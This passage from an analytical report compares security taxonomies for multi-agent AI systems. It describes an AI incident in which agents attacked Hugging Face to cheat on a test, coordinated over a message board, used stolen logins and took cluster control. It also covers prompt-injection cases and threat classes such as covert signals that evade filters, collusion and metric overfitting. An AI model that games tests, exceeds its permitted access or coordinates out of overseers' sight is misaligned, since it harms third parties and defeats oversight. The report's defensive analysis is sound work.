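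The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumptions, and many multi-agent attacks do not meet them. In the planted-package attack, the hostile line appears on a web page, in the research agent's notes and in a message to the planner, and the package comes from an outside supplier. A detector at any of four layers might therefore detect part of the attack. Chu's three examples of dangerous attacks each cross at least two layers, and Chu acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover attacks whose content spans layers.

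The proof also concerns alarms, although Chu's main text extends the claim to blocking. A control can limit an attack without detecting it. For example, the OpenClaw sandbox stopped the worm by discarding changes to a file.

For the same reasons, Chu's conclusion that every layer without a defence is exploitable in the worst case holds only if the attacker can do harm without leaving that layer. An instruction hidden in memory can bias later answers, but it must eventually trigger a tool to steal a file. The theorem is most useful as a reminder to check which data each detector reads and whether a given attack would change that data.

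### Does OWASP cover 65 percent of the threats?

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published the broadest comparison of frameworks as part of their response to NIST. They used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems. The comparison covers 193 main threats in nine categories, including memory poisoning, data leakage and trust exploitation. They scored 16 frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale, giving 3,088 scores.

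OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest overall, at 65.3 percent. It also scored highest for the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office scored highest for development and operation. Average scores across the frameworks were lowest for non-determinism (an agent may behave differently each time), at 1.231, followed by data leakage, at 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

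OWASP's score seems to conflict with the finding that no framework reaches majority coverage of any category. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 for no coverage to 3 for full coverage. OWASP's 65.3 percent of the maximum would then be an average of 1.96, slightly below the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues set as the expected minimum. A framework could reach this average by covering nearly every threat partially and none fully.

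A framework that covered nothing would still score 1 out of 3, or 33.3 percent. Measuring from that floor gives a lower figure for OWASP:

(1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 48 percent

OWASP ranks first under either calculation, because changing the scale this way does not change the order. But its score does not mean that it fully covers 126 of the 193 threats.

The same team drew up the threats and scored the coverage, so the results reflect one group's judgement. Another reader might consider a threat fully covered by OWASP where this team considered it only partly covered. Independent scorers could show how often that happens. OWASP's score of 1.96 is so close to the expected minimum of 2 that a few changes could raise it above that minimum.

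The percentages depend on how finely the team divided each problem, as well as on what the frameworks contain. At least four entries in the list of threats describe the same basic problem, an interface that hides part of a chain of tool calls from the user, and differ mainly in the kind of display. A framework that omits this problem can lose points four times. Other entries, such as hijacking a keyboard shortcut to approve a request, can also affect a single agent.

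### Proposed additions to OWASP's guide

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 additional classes of threat for OWASP's multi-agent guide and rated how well the guide already covered each. They found that it omitted ten and partly covered seven. The table applies some of the 17 to the online shop.

| Proposed threat | How it might arise | Coverage in the guide |
|---|---|---|
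| Unsafe delegation escalation | A reviewer inherits the coding agent's permissions and starts changing the website | None |
| Delegation pressure | The planner orders an installation despite a reviewer's objection | None |
| Covert coordination | The planner and a reviewer develop a private signal that gets text past a filter | None |
| Context distortion from monitoring | A security filter shortens "everywhere except the checkout page" to "everywhere" | None |
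| Metric overfitting | The agents write code that passes the tests but does not work | None |
| Goal drift | Each agent slightly rewords the task until the result no longer matches the owner's request | Partial |
| Emergent collusion | A reviewer approves all the coding agent's work because both get credit for finished tasks | Partial |

Context distortion is an unusual entry because a defence causes it. An owner who paraphrases messages to disrupt secret signals may also remove a restriction that the next agent needs.

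Some of the proposals concern reliability more than security. In "reasoning collapse", for example, a planner gives vague instructions and another agent attempts an impossible action. This is a security failure only if it breaks a protected property. OWASP's later Top 10 narrows several gaps by including inherited authority (ASI03), covert channels (ASI07) and collusion (ASI10).

Metric overfitting became more important 11 months after the proposal, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt had described a milder case in which agents insert keywords to satisfy an evaluation program. A security team has little reason to look for such behaviour if a taxonomy classifies it only as poor performance.

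### The delegation attack under five schemes

A forged error message led the online shop's coding agent to run an attacker's program. This attack is a good test of the taxonomies because every agent involved is honest. The table shows one reasonable way to classify it under each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Classification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Goal hijack (ASI01), privilege abuse (ASI03) and unexpected code execution (ASI05); also ASI07 on a broad reading | The order of the steps |
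| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection and agent flow manipulation | A specific label for authority misused through honest agents |
| MAESTRO | Foundation models, agent frameworks, infrastructure, and security and compliance | A standard name for the resulting failure |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection and AI Agent Clickbait | The planner's decision to pass the request on |
| Yang and colleagues | A1 → I1 → I2 → I4, ending in R6 | The attacker's wording and the specific defence to use |

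All five schemes cover the hostile web page. They differ most on the planner's decision to pass the request on. Microsoft's inter-agent trust escalation resembles this step, but no agent here lies about its identity or permissions. ATLAS describes how a page lures an agent into running something, but here one agent reads the page and another runs the program.

Yang and colleagues' path shows this separation. If the planner saves the request in its plan and a later session carries it out, the analyst adds I3, so the owner knows to clean the stored plan as well as block the page. The path does not include instructions for either step. The OWASP entries are more useful for that because they lead to practical measures, such as running new code in a sandbox.

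### The Hugging Face incident under the same schemes

The July 2026 incident is harder to classify because no outside criminal directed the agents.

| Scheme | Classification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Rogue agents (ASI10), privilege abuse through stolen logins (ASI03) and an unauthenticated message board (ASI07) | How the agents built on one another's discoveries |
| Microsoft | Inter-agent trust escalation, loosely, because agents accepted work from a self-appointed orchestrator | Open cooperation between agents that did not need to deceive one another |
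| MAESTRO | Agent ecosystem, infrastructure, and evaluation and observability | The message board, if the analyst's diagram shows each agent working alone |
| MITRE ATLAS | The steps that exploited AI software; ATT&CK covers most of the others | The agents' cooperation and its origin in training |
| Yang and colleagues | A3 → I2 → I3 → I4, ending in R1, R2, R4 and R5 | The source of the agents' intent |

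The A3 label fits awkwardly because it describes an adversary who controls member agents, and nobody controlled these agents. If an analyst treats the agents themselves as the adversary, the rest of the path fits well. The agents exchanged messages (I2), left files for later use (I3) and used stolen logins (I4). They lost the independence that the test required (R2), departed from their assigned tasks (R4) and obtained private code (R5).

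However, this classification is little help in preventing such incidents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' distinction between sources of intent is more useful. People had told the agents to complete hacking tasks, but the agents decided to attack a real company, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for tampering. A company that recorded the incident only as an intrusion by A3 might strengthen its sandboxes and leave the training unchanged.

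How well a taxonomy covers a threat also depends on who uses it. Hugging Face's defenders faced stolen logins and software flaws, which ATT&CK already had labels for. They could contain the intruders without knowing whether the attack came from one agent or 700. OpenAI needed to understand the group of agents because it ran the test, trained the model and could have removed the message board.

MAESTRO could have helped OpenAI before the incident, but only if someone had drawn the package store as a route between agents in the system diagram. By 27 June, OpenAI knew that agents exchanged messages there. From then on, an updated diagram would have shown a multi-agent system instead of the separate workers in the original design.

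### Speed is missing from the categories

None of the five schemes sorts attacks by speed. The ransomware attack that took agents under ten hours would receive the same labels if people had carried out the same steps over two weeks. Yet a security team could have time to stop the slower attack and not the faster one.

Chu's timescales do not fill this gap, because they measure the delay before an attack does harm. A T3 attack may stay in memory for six weeks and then steal a file within seconds. Yang and colleagues note that a defence meant to prevent harm must act before the harm becomes irreversible, but they attach no times to their path.

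An analyst could add the elapsed time at each interface. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained administrative control of several clusters about 6 hours and 36 minutes after their first command. Comparing such times with a team's usual response time would show whether detection and intervention (I6) could come early enough. The times describe only one incident, however, and do not guarantee the same margin in the next.

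### Entries that rest on thin evidence

Taxonomies list well-tested threats alongside speculative ones. Yang and colleagues' audit of 44 security evaluations helps to separate them, and their wider survey found especially little direct evidence for goal steering by peers and attacks on shared resources.

In goal steering, messages from other agents or information in shared memory turn an agent away from its authorised goal. The survey calls the evidence for this sparse, yet the audit lists it among the most common settings. Both can be true because the audit's label is broad. It codes 40 of the 44 evaluations as involving steering by peers or stored state, but only 27 of those 40 also record a goal failure (R4), the risk that steering typically leads to.

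Even a recorded change may be temporary or harmless. Convincing evidence would need a stated goal, a limit the agent must not cross, and a demonstration that interaction with other agents pushed it past that limit. For example, the shop's coding agent would have a goal failure in the sense of R4 if other agents persuaded it to edit a checkout page that the owner had placed off limits, but only a loss of performance if they persuaded it to choose a slower method.

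The survey identifies one study with direct evidence of attacks on shared resources, which covers the contagious blocking attack CORBA. It lists 13 studies in its main evidence for the manipulation of group decisions. The task-flooding attack on A2A's sample code adds some evidence for resource attacks, and OpenAI's agents provided an unplanned example when their heavy use of the package store crashed it.

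Evaluations of the better-studied threats have weaknesses too. Of the 21 evaluations in the audit that examined effects a single agent could also suffer, only six included the single-agent comparison needed to isolate the effect of interaction. An overlapping group of 36 examined effects that depend on relations between agents, and 12 of those varied the relation in question.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare because the thirteen evaluations that calculated one counted different events. A rate of 60 percent might mean in one study that 60 percent of agents obeyed a message, and in another that 60 percent of complete runs leaked data. An attack that fools six agents out of ten may still fail if it doesn't reach the agent with the permission the attacker needs.

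Researchers have studied coordination without an attacker even less. Only two of the 44 evaluations had no explicit attacker, and both concerned privacy. The Hugging Face incident therefore falls largely outside what researchers had tested, even though several taxonomies already had entries for collusion or rogue agents.

Baek and colleagues offer a simple improvement by recording the type of system in which researchers have tested each threat, alongside the part affected, the boundary crossed and the security property violated. Readers can then see whether the evidence for a multi-agent threat comes from a multi-agent system. If no test is recorded, the threat may still be real, and their map of tests covers only studies that released code, data or other materials.

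### One taxonomy or several?

The case for several taxonomies is that people use them for different jobs. A developer choosing safeguards can work from OWASP's entries, while an investigator reconstructing an intrusion needs the finer steps in ATLAS and ATT&CK. A single list detailed enough for the investigator would be too long for the developer.

Chu adds that one label can group attacks that need different defences. Chu places both a jailbreak that passes between agents and a machine-optimised string that defeats one model's safety training under OWASP's older category of prompt injection. Authenticated messages and a mix of models may help against the jailbreak, but the string calls for changes to the model's training. A second taxonomy, organised by layer, separates the two attacks.

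Settling on one scheme now could also freeze categories that are still changing quickly. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy after 14 months, and MITRE updates ATLAS monthly.

The argument for a single taxonomy is that companies cannot compare or combine their figures if they classify the same attack differently. Converting between taxonomies is also laborious, since converting directly between every pair of Nguyen and colleagues' 16 frameworks would require 120 tables (16 × 15 ÷ 2), and each new version of a framework could make some of them obsolete.

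A shared incident record would meet much of this need without replacing the existing lists. Investigators would record the starting position, the interfaces crossed, the resulting harm, the source of intent and the time of each step. Each framework would then need only one conversion table, for a total of 16. Yang and colleagues' path already includes the first three fields.

The information is hard to obtain because investigators need logs that connect a web page to a message, a stored plan and a command. In the audit, 20 evaluations examined the full record of a run, but only one reported an explicit graph of how events depended on each other.
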